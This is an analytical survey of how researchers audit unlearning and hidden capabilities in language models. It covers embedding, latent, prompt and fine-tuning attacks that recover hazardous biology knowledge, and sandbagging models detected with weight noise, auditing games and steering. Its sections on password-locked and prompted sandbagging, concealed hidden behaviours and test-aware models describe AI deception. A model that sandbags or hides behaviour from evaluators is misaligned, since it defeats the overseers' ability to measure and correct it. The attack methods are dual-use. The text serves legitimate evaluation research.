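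The audit is also narrower than its name suggests, because its classifiers detect whether a text belonged to the forgotten data, not whether the model can state the facts in it. A model might recognize a forbidden topic without being able to state any facts about it. A model that suppresses its answers on a topic has to recognize that topic somehow.

The published figures look rough. If every unlearning method started from the same Llama model, unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the same total for each method, but the totals are 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 bits for RMU. The gap between the best and worst methods is probably real, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

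### How much text an attack can dictate

All of these experiments assume that the recovered behavior comes from the model rather than from the attack. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much an attack can contribute by itself. Fort gave models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters a string of random tokens and chose another random string as the target. The attack changed the first few input tokens' vectors just after the embedding step until the model's continuation matched the target exactly. Fort set no limit on the size of the perturbation.

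The longest target that the attack could force, with success in half of all attempts, followed a simple law:

t_max = κ × f × a / n.

Here a is the number of input vectors the attacker controls, f is the share of the numbers in each vector that the attacker may change, and n is the number of inputs on which the same perturbation has to work, each with its own target. The constant κ, which depends on the model, is the number of output tokens the attacker can dictate on one input by fully controlling one vector. Fort found κ to be about 24 for a model with 70 million parameters, 105 for one with 2.8 billion, and between 119 and 128 for one with 1.4 billion, depending on which experiments go into the estimate.

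An attacker restricted to text has far less control. In the smallest of these three models, Fort had to replace about eight input tokens to determine a single output token, so the embedding attack was about 200 times as powerful per input position. Fort attributes this to a vector holding more information than a token. In that model, a vector holds 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, while choosing one of about 50,000 tokens takes only 16 bits. This would predict a ratio of about 500, which is reasonably close for such a simple theory.

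Inserting up to 100 random tokens between the altered vector and the output made no visible difference to the vector's control, and with 2,000 tokens in between, one vector could still dictate about eight output tokens. Fort used random targets because a model can't have learned them, and reports that early trials with natural text gave similar results. The paper leaves perturbations of limited size for later work, so the law may overstate what small perturbations can do.

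"Sirius Black" is only a few tokens long. If a tester optimizes an embedding until the model says it, the result shows only that the attack worked, because the same method could have forced any other name just as easily.

Chen and colleagues showed that this can invalidate a test of unlearning. They tested Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before any training on TOFU, after learning the TOFU facts, and after one of seven unlearning methods. They appended free vectors to each question, optimized them to make the model produce the exact text of the correct answer, and counted how many vectors this took. If unlearning worked, the unlearned models should have needed more vectors than the model that had just learned the answer.

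It took about three vectors every time. The averages for Llama 2 were 3.07 before it had seen TOFU, 2.95 after it had learned the facts, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning. The numbers varied so much between questions that these averages alone wouldn't rule out a small difference. But when Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 optimization steps instead of 3,000, one or two vectors were enough for every answer. The authors in TOFU are fictional and Llama 2 is older than the benchmark, so the untouched Llama 2 had no way of knowing the facts. (Chen and colleagues note that they can't guarantee this for models that came out after TOFU.)

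The next experiment used strings of random characters as the target. A single vector could make a model output 150 random characters, and ten vectors could produce more than 400. A string of 150 characters drawn from 94 possibilities contains about 980 bits of information. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, which is more than enough to encode the string.

Chen and colleagues conclude that embedding attacks are too powerful for auditing unlearning. Their experiment supports this for attacks that aim at the answer itself, but Schwinn and colleagues aimed at phrases that left the answer out. Such a target doesn't indicate which name to produce, so a correct name has to come from the model or from a lucky guess. An attack's value for auditing therefore depends on how much of the output was already in the target.

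### A proof that any output has an input

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that a standard transformer can produce any output if someone controls its input embeddings. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it.

The proof relies on each layer adding an update to the vector it receives. Modern transformers normalize the vector before computing the update, so the update can't exceed some maximum size, however large the vector is. Suppose the vector is a single number, the update always lies between −3 and 3, and we want the layer to output 10. An input of 7 gives an output of at most 10, and an input of 13 gives at least 10. Since the output changes continuously with the input, some input from 7 to 13 gives exactly 10.

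For real vectors, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces this last step. To reach a target y, Jiang and Haghtalab consider the function that sends x to y − update(x). Because the update has a maximum size, the function maps a large enough ball into itself, and Brouwer's theorem says that any continuous function of this kind leaves some point x* unchanged. Then x* = y − update(x*), so x* + update(x*) = y, which means the layer turns x* into the target. Since this works for every layer, we can trace a final output back through the whole stack to an input.

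This argument does not depend on how the network was trained, so it applies equally to a model that knows a fact, a model that has forgotten it, and an untrained network with random weights. A perfect embedding attack with an unlimited budget and the answer as its target would succeed on all three, so its success could not distinguish them.

Jiang and Haghtalab found input embeddings for which the last layer of GPT-2 produces a 37-word sentence from a New York Times article published in 2025, years after GPT-2 was released. They warn against treating a model's output as proof that the model memorized a private or copyrighted text, especially when somebody has manipulated the input in an unusual way.

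The theorem assumes direct control of the embeddings, which a user typing a prompt doesn't have, and it doesn't cover token-by-token generation. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their results don't directly apply to prompts, so the theorem doesn't show that every text has a prompt that elicits it. It also proves only that a suitable input exists. Finding that input may take too much computation, and the input may be very large or unlike anything the model normally receives, in which case an attack with a modest budget couldn't use it.

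In the theorem, the attacker also has one input vector for every output position, so it doesn't explain how a single vector can determine a hundred tokens. Experiments by Fort and by Chen and colleagues provide the evidence that it can.

Most importantly for tests of knowledge, the attacker must already know the target text. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that forcing a model to produce a known text reveals nothing new, but that many jailbreaks force only a short opening, such as "Sure, the answer is", and let the model continue. The theorem explains why an attacker can force the opening, but not why the continuation is correct.

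### Controls against supplied answers

The simplest precaution is to leave the answer out of the target, but the opening phrase can still help the model produce it. Schwinn and colleagues had the model continue after the affirmative phrase, and some of their phrases seem to lead up to the missing name. The experiment with the fictitious author from Kuwait City showed that the start of a sentence can be enough to bring back a forgotten name without any attack. A tester can check this by typing the same opening as ordinary text after the question. If the model answers correctly as often as it did under attack, the perturbation contributed nothing.

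Fort's law quantifies how much universal perturbations help. The amount of text an attack can dictate per question is inversely proportional to n, the number of questions that share the perturbation. With κ at 100, one vector shared among 55 questions could dictate just under two tokens per question, which is too few for a long answer but possibly enough for a short name.

Multiple-choice questions are even more vulnerable. A hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 amount to about 1,560 bits, and picking one of four options takes only two bits, so a single vector could in principle store the answers to about 780 questions. Fort tested only up to eight inputs at once, so this estimate extrapolates the law far beyond the tested range. Still, it suggests that Che and colleagues, who use only universal attacks in their benchmark, can't rely on universality alone if they score an attack on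 the questions they used to optimize it.

Testers can avoid this problem by optimizing the perturbation on one set of questions and scoring it on another, so that it can't have stored the answers it is scored on. Schwinn and colleagues optimized a single vector on a quarter of their Harry Potter questions and recovered 28.6 percent of the rest (about 12 of 42), close to the 30.9 percent they got without holding any back. When they held out half of the questions, they recovered 17.9 percent of those (about 5 of 28). With so few questions, the difference between the two held-out results may be due to chance.

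A correct answer to a held-out question may be a guess. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia without certain articles and tested it on facts that appeared only in those articles. For some of these facts, the model still rated the correct answer as more likely than the alternatives, probably because it could infer them from related articles. Giving a model the same number of tries without an attack shows how many correct answers come from guessing and repeated tries, which accounted for most of them in the Harry Potter experiment.

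Random perturbations of equal size test whether refusal is so fragile that any disturbance of that size would stop it. *Recoverable but Unused* rules this out for the refusals it tested, because removing a random direction ended none of them. This control supports the claim that a particular direction matters, but it is little help in deciding where a recovered fact came from. A random vector doesn't contain any answers, so its failure to recover a fact can't show that an optimized vector is also free of them.

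The most direct control, based on Kaur's arithmetic, is to run the same attack on a model that never had the behavior. When Chen and colleagues did this with exact answers as targets, the attack succeeded about as easily as it had on the cleaned models, so its success on those models didn't show whether the behavior had been removed.

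## A comparison of eleven attacks on the same models

The experiments on Harry Potter, TOFU and refusals used different models and measures, so their results can't show how latent attacks compare with prompts or fine-tuning. Che and colleagues ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on the same 65 models, which makes their study the most direct test of whether latent attacks predict what prompts can do.

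Che and colleagues had two reasons to compare the attacks. If anyone can download a model's weights, tampering is itself a threat. If a company keeps the weights private, users can only send prompts, and tampering matters only as a stand-in for prompt attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Since those attacks can't be tested, the researchers substituted five prompt attacks that they had kept out of the models' training.

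### Sixty-five versions of one model

All 65 models are versions of the chat model of Llama 3 8B. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to it to try to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon. The training data for each method included 1,600 passages of hazardous biology for the model to forget and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages to protect its other abilities. They saved eight checkpoints from each training run, which gave 64 models with different degrees of unlearning. The 65th was a public model from the developers of TAR, one of the eight methods.

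The measure is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Guessing gives 0.25, and the original model scored 0.70.

A model can also fall to 0.25 because training has damaged it so badly that it can't answer anything. The study's unlearning score therefore subtracts the loss in general ability from the loss in hazardous knowledge:

unlearning score = (drop in WMDP-Bio − drop in utility) / (original WMDP-Bio − 0.25).

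Utility is a weighted average of three general benchmarks. MMLU and AGIEval, which use multiple-choice questions, count for a quarter each. MT-Bench, which uses long written answers, counts for half. An unlearning score of 1 means the model can only guess on hazardous biology questions and has lost no utility. The original model scores 0 by definition.

For example, ELM trains a model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject. Its best checkpoint scored 0.24 on WMDP-Bio, 0.46 lower than the original model. Its utility was 0.25 × 0.59 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.62, which is 0.03 lower than the original's utility of about 0.65. Its unlearning score is therefore (0.46 − 0.03) / 0.45, or about 0.95.

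### Five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks

Two of the prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, use gradients to choose tokens. BEAST builds a string of tokens that the model rates as likely. In a version of PAIR, another language model writes a suffix and revises it based on how well it worked. The fifth attack is a manually written introduction that presents the questions as part of an answer key checked by experts.

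The two latent attacks act on the sentence that introduces the biology questions. One perturbs its input embeddings and the other its activations at layer 5, each within an L2 budget. The remaining four attacks change the weights. Pruning deletes the 15 percent of weights that seem to matter least. Benign fine-tuning trains the model briefly on Wikipedia text. The two adversarial fine-tuning attacks train it on biology text, one by adjusting all the weights and the other by training a small add-on to them (LoRA).

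Che and colleagues set aside 64 questions, about 5 percent of the test, and optimized their universal prompt and latent attacks on them. This addresses the worry about stored answers.

Requiring the attacks to be universal makes the prompt attacks weaker than they would normally be. PAIR was designed to write a new prompt for each request, and GCG often fits a suffix to each one. A real user could also rephrase a question until it worked. Che and colleagues tried two more prompt attacks, one that fills the prompt with many examples and one that translates the questions, but left them out because they consistently failed.

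The latent attack was not at full strength either. Sheshadri and colleagues usually perturb four layers, and this attack perturbed only layer 5. Representation rerouting (RR), one of the unlearning methods, mainly targets the activations at layers 10 and 20, so the perturbation still has to pass through those layers. Perturbing a later layer might have recovered more, or less.

The tampering attacks mostly took less compute. Each latent attack took 600 forward passes and 600 backward passes to compute gradients, while GCG took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes. BEAST took 630 forward passes, which was less compute than the latent attacks. By the study's count, fine-tuning took at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes.

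### How much knowledge came back

The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for the original model and for the best checkpoint from five of the eight methods.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
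| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

A tester who had only the five prompt attacks would have concluded that RR worked almost perfectly. The best of them raised the RR model's score by 2 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise because a guesser's score on about 1,200 questions typically varies by a little over 1 point by chance, and picking the best of five results tends to exaggerate the gain. The best tampering attack raised the same model's score by 40 points. Tampering raised ELM's score by 47 points, to slightly above the original model's score before any attack.

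Prompt attacks also raised the original model's score, from 0.70 to 0.75, although that model had nothing to recover. Some prompts evidently improve test scores in general, so a gain of a few points on an unlearned model isn't necessarily recovered knowledge. ELM's 14-point gain under prompting is harder to explain this way.

The large gains in the tampering column come mainly from fine-tuning rather than latent attacks. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning recovered more than 30 points of accuracy from every method that left the model useful. They say these attacks took no more than 16 steps and 128 examples, although their appendix lists some with 400 examples and up to 50 steps. But one attack that took a single step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology still raised accuracy by more than 25 points on six of the eight methods.

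This one-step attack is the study's best evidence of suppression. The passages came from a collection of text covering the biology that developers want a model to retain, so they are unlikely to have contained the answers. A single training step can also teach a model very little. The hazardous knowledge must therefore have been mostly intact, and a small change to the weights was enough to make the model use it again.

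TAR resisted better, with only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raising its score by more than 10 points. But its MT-Bench score was 0.12, barely above the minimum of 0.10, and Che and colleagues found that the model struggled to write fluent text. If a model can barely answer any question, its failure to answer questions about hazardous biology is weak evidence that this knowledge in particular was removed.

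### Latent attacks on their own

Che and colleagues plotted each tampering attack's gains against the prompt attacks' gains, with one point per model. Models that were more vulnerable to embedding attacks, latent attacks, pruning or benign fine-tuning also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks, but adversarial fine-tuning did not show this pattern.

The figures below come from *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the study in which the consulting company OwnYourAI lists a correlation and a success rate for each attack. Because this is a secondary source, its figures are less trustworthy than the study's own. Its 98 percent success rate for adversarial fine-tuning does match the study, in which the better of the two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models.

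| Attack | Correlation with prompt attacks | How often it beat prompt attacks | Average strength relative to prompt attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 0.58 | 54% | 0.99 |
| Activations at layer 5 | 0.66 | 72% | 2.94 |
| Pruning | 0.87 | 20% | 0.17 |
| Benign fine-tuning | 0.84 | 51% | 1.72 |
| Best adversarial fine-tuning | −0.16 | 98% | 8.12 |

If the percentages are shares of the 65 models, the embedding attack outperformed prompts on 35 models and the layer-5 attack outperformed them on 47. Prompts therefore did better than the embedding attack on about 30 models and better than the layer-5 attack on about 18. Both latent attacks had a limited budget and could change only one introductory sentence, so they searched a different region than the prompts did, and sometimes a worse one.

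A ratio in the last column can be large even when both gains are small. If the best prompt attack gains 1 point on a model and a latent attack gains 6, the ratio is 6. RR and PB&J gained only 1 or 2 points under prompting, so a few models like these could greatly raise the average ratio.

The correlations are also limited because the 65 models aren't independent of one another. They come from eight training runs plus one public release, and neighboring checkpoints from the same run are nearly the same model. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat their p-values as formal tests. They also weight the correlations by unlearning score, so the models that training damaged most contribute little. In effect, the correlations depend on about half a dozen methods.

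### An attack the experimenters didn't know

Across the 65 models, the correlations between the five prompt attacks' success rates ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, so predicting one of them from another kind of attack isn't much like predicting something new. For a harder test, staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a proprietary prompt attack that only the co-authors affiliated with the Institute knew.

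All the correlations were weaker this time. Che and colleagues still describe pruning and benign fine-tuning as clearly correlated with the Institute's attack, but no longer say this of embedding and latent attacks. Adversarial fine-tuning did at least as well as the secret attack on 60 of 65 models, down from 64.

A model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio predicted its result on the Institute's own test of hazardous biology fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64. Che and colleagues then tested whether the success of tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio could predict the part of the result that ordinary accuracy left unexplained. It mostly couldn't, again with the exception of pruning and benign fine-tuning. They conclude that tampering attacks can be informative about new attacks but not necessarily about new tasks.

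A tester would normally run several attacks and combine the results. Che and colleagues used linear regression to predict how well the best prompt attack would do on each model from the results of a few other attacks. They fitted each regression without the models from one unlearning method, then tested it on those models. With four attacks as inputs, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. Squared, these correlations correspond to 59 and 69 percent of the variation in outcomes.

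Some of this gain may come from having more combinations to choose from. The comparison is between the best set made up only of prompt attacks and the best set of any kind. Twelve attacks, counting the Institute's, form 495 sets of four, and only 15 of these are prompt-only. Since those 15 are among the 495, the best set of any kind can't be worse than the best prompt-only set.

Each of the five best sets of three attacks included at least one tampering attack, which is further support for tampering. The embedding attack appeared in two of these sets, including the one with the lowest error, and the attack on layer 5 appeared in none. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve the regression when it predicted the average success of prompt attacks rather than the success of the best one.

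Che and colleagues think their experiment understates the value of tampering. They argue that GCG and AutoPrompt, the two strongest prompt attacks, are so similar that the success of each predicts the success of the other, and that future attacks may be less familiar. This is a reasonable argument against relying on prompt attacks alone, but an unfamiliar attack may also be harder to predict from tampering, as the Institute's attack was.

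### Whether the attacks exploit the same weakness

If prompts and perturbations work by restoring the same suppressed mechanisms, a tester has reason to expect the success of one to predict the success of the other. Che and colleagues looked for signs of shared mechanisms by measuring how much each attack raised each model's accuracy, then using principal component analysis to find a few underlying patterns in the results. Three patterns accounted for 89 percent of the variation. They take this as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

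The evidence is weaker than it looks in the figure. Five of the eleven columns were prompt attacks that nearly duplicate one another, so a few patterns were bound to account for much of the variation in the table. The analysis also gives more weight to attacks whose gains vary more, because the method, as described, centers each column but doesn't rescale it. An attack whose gains vary by 15 points from model to model contributes 25 times as much variance as one whose gains vary by 3. The strongest pattern mostly separates adversarial fine-tuning from the other attacks.

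A second analysis grouped the attacks by how similarly they ranked the models. Latent attacks were closer to prompt attacks than the two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning were to each other. Pruning and benign fine-tuning were next to the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. Similar success rates are only indirect evidence that attacks share a mechanism, since a lightly unlearned checkpoint may be easy to attack with any method.

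Che and colleagues also tried to find out what makes some unlearning more robust. They suspected that it depended on how much training had changed the rank of the activations on hazardous text, which is roughly the number of independent directions the activations use. They found no such relationship.

### The same comparison on refusals

In a smaller experiment, Che and colleagues attacked nine existing versions of the same Llama model. Developers had trained eight to refuse harmful requests and one to comply with everything. An automatic grader scored how fully each model complied.

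Adversarial fine-tuning beat the best prompt attack on eight of the nine models. The exception was the model without refusal training, which had little resistance for fine-tuning to remove. There was no clear correlation between the success of tampering and prompt attacks, but nine models are too few to rule one out. Three components explained 96 percent of the variation here, which is less impressive with only nine models.

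They then tested Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. The tampering attacks' success rates correlated with Cascade's but generally didn't exceed them. The comparison may be unfair to the tampering attacks, which used only one turn. But real users can hold long conversations, and a tester who used the tampering attacks to estimate the worst case would have underestimated what Cascade could do.

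### What a conservative estimate is worth

A conservative estimate errs toward overstating the danger. Che and colleagues borrow the idea from engineering, where a building has to withstand several times its expected load. To estimate conservatively what prompts can do, a tester needs an attack that usually does better than prompts.

This is a different property from being predictive. Suppose the best prompt attack recovers 2, 6 and 10 points from three models. An attack that recovers 1, 3 and 5 points predicts those results perfectly but understates the recovery every time. Pruning resembles this attack. Adversarial fine-tuning is more like an attack that recovers 40, 45 and 40 points, which overstates the recovery every time and has zero correlation with the prompt attack. In the results above, fine-tuning reversed the order of RMU and RR, with RMU leaking more under prompting (0.34 against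 0.28) but less under tampering (0.57 against 0.66).

Neither property makes an attack's result an upper bound, which would require showing that no prompt can do better. Fine-tuning has a good record against particular prompt attacks, but it fell short of the five known attacks on one of 65 models and of the secret attack on five. Cascade generally matched or exceeded the tampering attacks on the refusal models. The margin of safety seems to shrink as the prompt attacks get better, although Cascade's result comes from a different task.

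In the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025), one of the study's lead researchers, argues for testing models with fine-tuning even when users will never have access to the weights. If few-shot fine-tuning, on only a handful of examples, can't bring out a harmful capability, prompts probably can't either. Casper suggests that developers of closed models could use this reasoning as the basis for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release.

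The inference is sensible, but so far it has applied to almost nothing. Every method in the study that left the model useful failed the fine-tuning test, including RR, even though the five prompt attacks extracted almost nothing from it. Because every useful model fails, the test can show developers that their methods don't remove knowledge, but not which of these models is safer to offer to users who can only send prompts.

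Latent attacks did better than prompts on somewhat more than half of the models and predicted prompt success moderately well, but they were less predictive than pruning and much less conservative than fine-tuning. If a tester could run only one attack to check whether a model had lost its knowledge of hazardous biology, these results would favor fine-tuning.

All 65 models descend from one that knew the biology, so the study lacks a control that never learned it and can't provide a false alarm rate for any of the attacks. The original model is a partial control. Tampering raised its score by only 1 point, so the attacks taught little to a model that already knew the material, but they might teach more to a model without that knowledge.

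### Other models and other facts

Che and colleagues caution that other models may behave differently from Llama 3 8B. Later work supports parts of their result. *TamperBench* (2026) collects fine-tuning attacks, including some multilingual ones, into a common test that measures how harmful and how useful a model is after tampering. It notes that tampering can now be done with few resources, using LoRA or abliteration, the informal name for removing a model's refusal direction. This work on tamper resistance is relevant to the first of the two reasons for the comparison, the threat to models with public weights.

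*UnlearningSoup* (2026) compares prompt attacks with relearning attacks, which fine-tune a model to bring back what it lost. On a smaller Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, that had been trained to unlearn TOFU's fictional authors, relearning attacks were substantially stronger. This agrees with the ranking of fine-tuning above prompts, on a different model and kind of knowledge, but it doesn't test whether the success of latent attacks predicts the success of prompts. The evidence for that prediction appears to come only from the 65 models.

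Fine-tuning can also supply knowledge, just as an embedding attack can supply an answer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning models on some of TOFU's invented people and asking them multiple-choice questions about others. Learning about one person should not help a model answer a question about another, but accuracy on the held-out people rose significantly. How much the models appeared to relearn also depended on whether the fine-tuning data had the same format as the test.

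This matters most for the attacks that trained on hazardous biology, because that text covers the subject of the test. It matters less for the single training step on harmless passages. Those passages were also ordinary text rather than multiple-choice questions, so the model had little chance to learn either the facts or the format of the test.

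## Tests on models with a behavior hidden on purpose

Researchers who train a hidden behavior into a model themselves can have the control that Che and colleagues lacked. They know which behavior the test should find, so they can count misses, and they can count false alarms by running the same test on a version without the behavior.

In many of these experiments, researchers make a model sandbag, or perform worse on a test than it could. They usually do this by password-locking the model, which means training it to answer like a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the model looks as if training had removed a capability, but the researchers can add the password to measure how much of the capability remains. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, note that developers could also cause sandbagging accidentally by using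 a shallow unlearning method that fails to remove a dangerous capability.

### Random noise in the weights

The simplest perturbation is random noise, which requires no search. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) add it to a model's weights. They reason that sandbagging depends on some mechanism in addition to the ability, and that noise may break this mechanism while leaving part of the ability intact. Noise should only worsen the results of a model that is already performing at full ability.

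They draw the noise for each weight from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They raise σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, test the model at each step, and repeat the sweep with five sets of random draws. The result is an improvement ratio:

improvement ratio = best accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise.

The table gives some of their results. In the "normal" condition, the same model receives the password or a prompt to answer correctly.

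| Model and test | Cause of the sandbagging | Ratio when sandbagging | Ratio when normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | Prompt | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Phi-3 medium, school science | Prompt | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school math | Password lock | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large, school math | Notes the model reads | 1.52 | 1.08 |

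In every pairing of model and test, noise helped the sandbagging version more than the normal one. In 82 percent of single sweeps, the sandbagging version's ratio exceeded the highest ratio seen in the normal version. Tice and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to detect sandbagging from the ratio alone, and tested it on models not used in its training. Its accuracy averaged 96 percent across models, with about 11 errors in 206 readings.

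The normal versions are a weaker control than these figures suggest. A model that gets 75 percent of the answers right can't have a ratio above 1.33, while one that gets 25 percent right can reach 4. Luck also matters more at low scores, since ten extra correct answers out of 100 give a ratio of 1.13 from a start of 75 and 1.4 from a start of 25. A tester wants to know whether a low score comes from hidden ability or a weak model, so the right control is a model that scores 25 percent because it can't do better.

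Guessing may also explain the very high ratio for Phi-3 medium. The model was prompted to get the vast majority of multiple-choice questions wrong, and a ratio of 10.29 means it scored below 10 percent without noise. If noise made the model ignore the instruction and guess, its score would more than double without any knowledge being recovered. Guessing can't explain the result for DeepSeek Math, which has to work out a number.

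Tice and colleagues tested Mistral Large, which had not been trained to sandbag. They asked it to do its best, but had it read developers' notes stating that a score above 5 percent in arithmetic would lead to unlearning. It solved two thirds of 30 problems, and with the right noise it solved all 30. The model also returned to full performance when the experimenters deleted the system prompt's phrase about someone monitoring the answers.

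### Random noise in the activations

Roger (2025), in *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, added random noise to the activations instead. Most of the experiments added vectors of various lengths at layer 7 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Roger compared random vectors with vectors from MELBO, a method that searches for perturbations with a large effect on later layers without needing a specified target behavior.

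One experiment gave the model worked examples in which a small square marked the correct option, then put the square beside a wrong option. The model usually chose the marked option, and when asked why, it usually didn't mention the square. Both kinds of vector made it mention the square more often, MELBO's more efficiently. When Roger removed the squares from the examples, the model never mentioned them under any perturbation, so this test produced no false alarms. Noise also produced more truthful answers to a four-year-old's question about Santa Claus, and more correct sums from a model told to answer like a toddler who can't count.

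The results were much worse on a password-locked math model. On 32 competition problems, noise gave no improvement when the model always chose its most likely next token. When the model chose tokens with some randomness, the best of 100 noise vectors gave a small improvement. Some of that may be luck, because a model that solves 3 percent of such problems would typically get about four of the 32 right in the best of 100 runs without noise. Roger also tried using the noise to produce correct answers for further training, but this never helped.

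Damage to the model's math ability doesn't explain the failure. With the password in the prompt, the model kept most of its performance until the noise was quite large, so some noise levels left the ability mostly intact but still didn't unlock it. The hidden behavior was harder to bring out here than in the other experiments because a math solution takes many correct steps in a row, while an admission about a square takes a few words.

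An optimized perturbation did better than random noise. In a reply to the post, the developer of a newer version of MELBO reported a vector that raised a password-locked DeepSeek model's score on competition math from 3 to 23 percent. This suggests that random noise missed directions that a search could find.

Roger points out that a low success rate can still be useful if somebody can check the answers. A correct solution to a hard problem is good evidence of ability even if noise produces it once in a thousand tries. But if a model under noise says that it has bad intentions, this may reflect something real, or it may be one of the many strange things that noise makes models write.

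### An auditing game with decoys

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and two other organizations, tested these methods against a red team that was trying to defeat them. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team had to find which models sandbagged without knowing how many did or how the red team had trained them. It first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

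The red team gave some of the models odd habits to attract suspicion. The table gives the blue team's confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
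| Yew | Harmless 8B model padded with 300 idle layers | 95% | 95% |

Before it could train the models, the blue team missed one of the two sandbaggers and raised false alarms on all three harmless models. Once it could train them, it still missed one sandbagger and raised two false alarms. Five models are too few to estimate error rates, and the scoring rules probably encouraged exaggerated confidence. But if these rates held in general, a warning from the team would be slight evidence against sandbagging.

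Prompting caused many of the errors. The blue team tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and looked for surprising improvements, but harmless models improved about as much as the sandbaggers. Classifiers meant to detect deception from activations correctly flagged Cedar, but double negatives also triggered them.

Training on one correct example, written by a stronger model, worked best. It raised Cedar's score on a reasoning test from 75 to 92 percent, slightly above the 90 percent it reached with its password. The blue team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking tasks. When Taylor and colleagues later did, Oak's score rose from 28 to 64 percent. The password raised it only to 41 percent, so a tester would have greatly overestimated what Oak was hiding. Baobab also gained 10 points on a science test, although it wasn't hiding anything.

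Taylor and colleagues cite *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues, as earlier evidence that training on a few examples unlocks password-locked models. Training models to comply with harmful requests had also worked in that study, but in Taylor and colleagues' game it stopped the models' refusals without raising the sandbaggers' scores. The earlier work had often used training data closer to the test questions.

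After the game, Taylor and colleagues also tried weight noise on Cedar and Oak. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well, with spreads of 0.12 and 0.08. If those spreads are standard deviations and the ratios follow a bell curve, a sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than a task where the models performed well only about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The passwords raised scores by factors of roughly 1.2 to 1.9 on the tasks with clear sandbagging, so noise usually recovered little of the hidden performance.

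Noise also improved the unlocked versions. Across locked and unlocked models, the improvement ratio correlated at 0.74 with how far a model had fallen below the original model it came from. Taylor and colleagues conclude that noise detects underperformance whether or not it is strategic. This is less of a problem for a tester checking whether a capability remains than it was for the blue team, who had to tell sandbagging from harmless underperformance. Taylor and colleagues didn't run the noise test on Yew, a model that scores badly because it is weak. That test would have provided the control that Tice and colleagues lacked.

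### Steering compared with prompting

Steering vectors have given mixed results on planted behaviors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to admit to the behavior. A language model acting as an investigator then questioned each model with various tools and made ten guesses at the hidden behavior.

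With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of its runs. The experimenters computed an "honesty" vector from the difference between honest and dishonest answers, and one extra tool added this vector at layer 40. With this tool, success fell to 22.3 percent. The best tool had another model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, and raised success to 58 percent.

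The poor result may have come from that particular vector. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) rebuilt the honesty tool with new contrasting examples and a different way of applying the vector. On the benchmark's easier models, which had learned their behavior from documents, the agent succeeded 83 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 42 to 44 percent without steering.

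AuditBench can measure misses but not false alarms, because all 56 of its models have a hidden behavior. An agent that has to make ten guesses would also make ten guesses about a model without one, so the benchmark can't show whether a better steering vector also makes agents report behaviors that aren't there.

Hua and colleagues used steering against a different kind of concealment, in which a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hua's team trained a model to add type hints, a kind of optional label in Python code, during tests but not in ordinary use. Steering its activations toward "deployment" made it add type hints less often, so it acted more as it would with real users.

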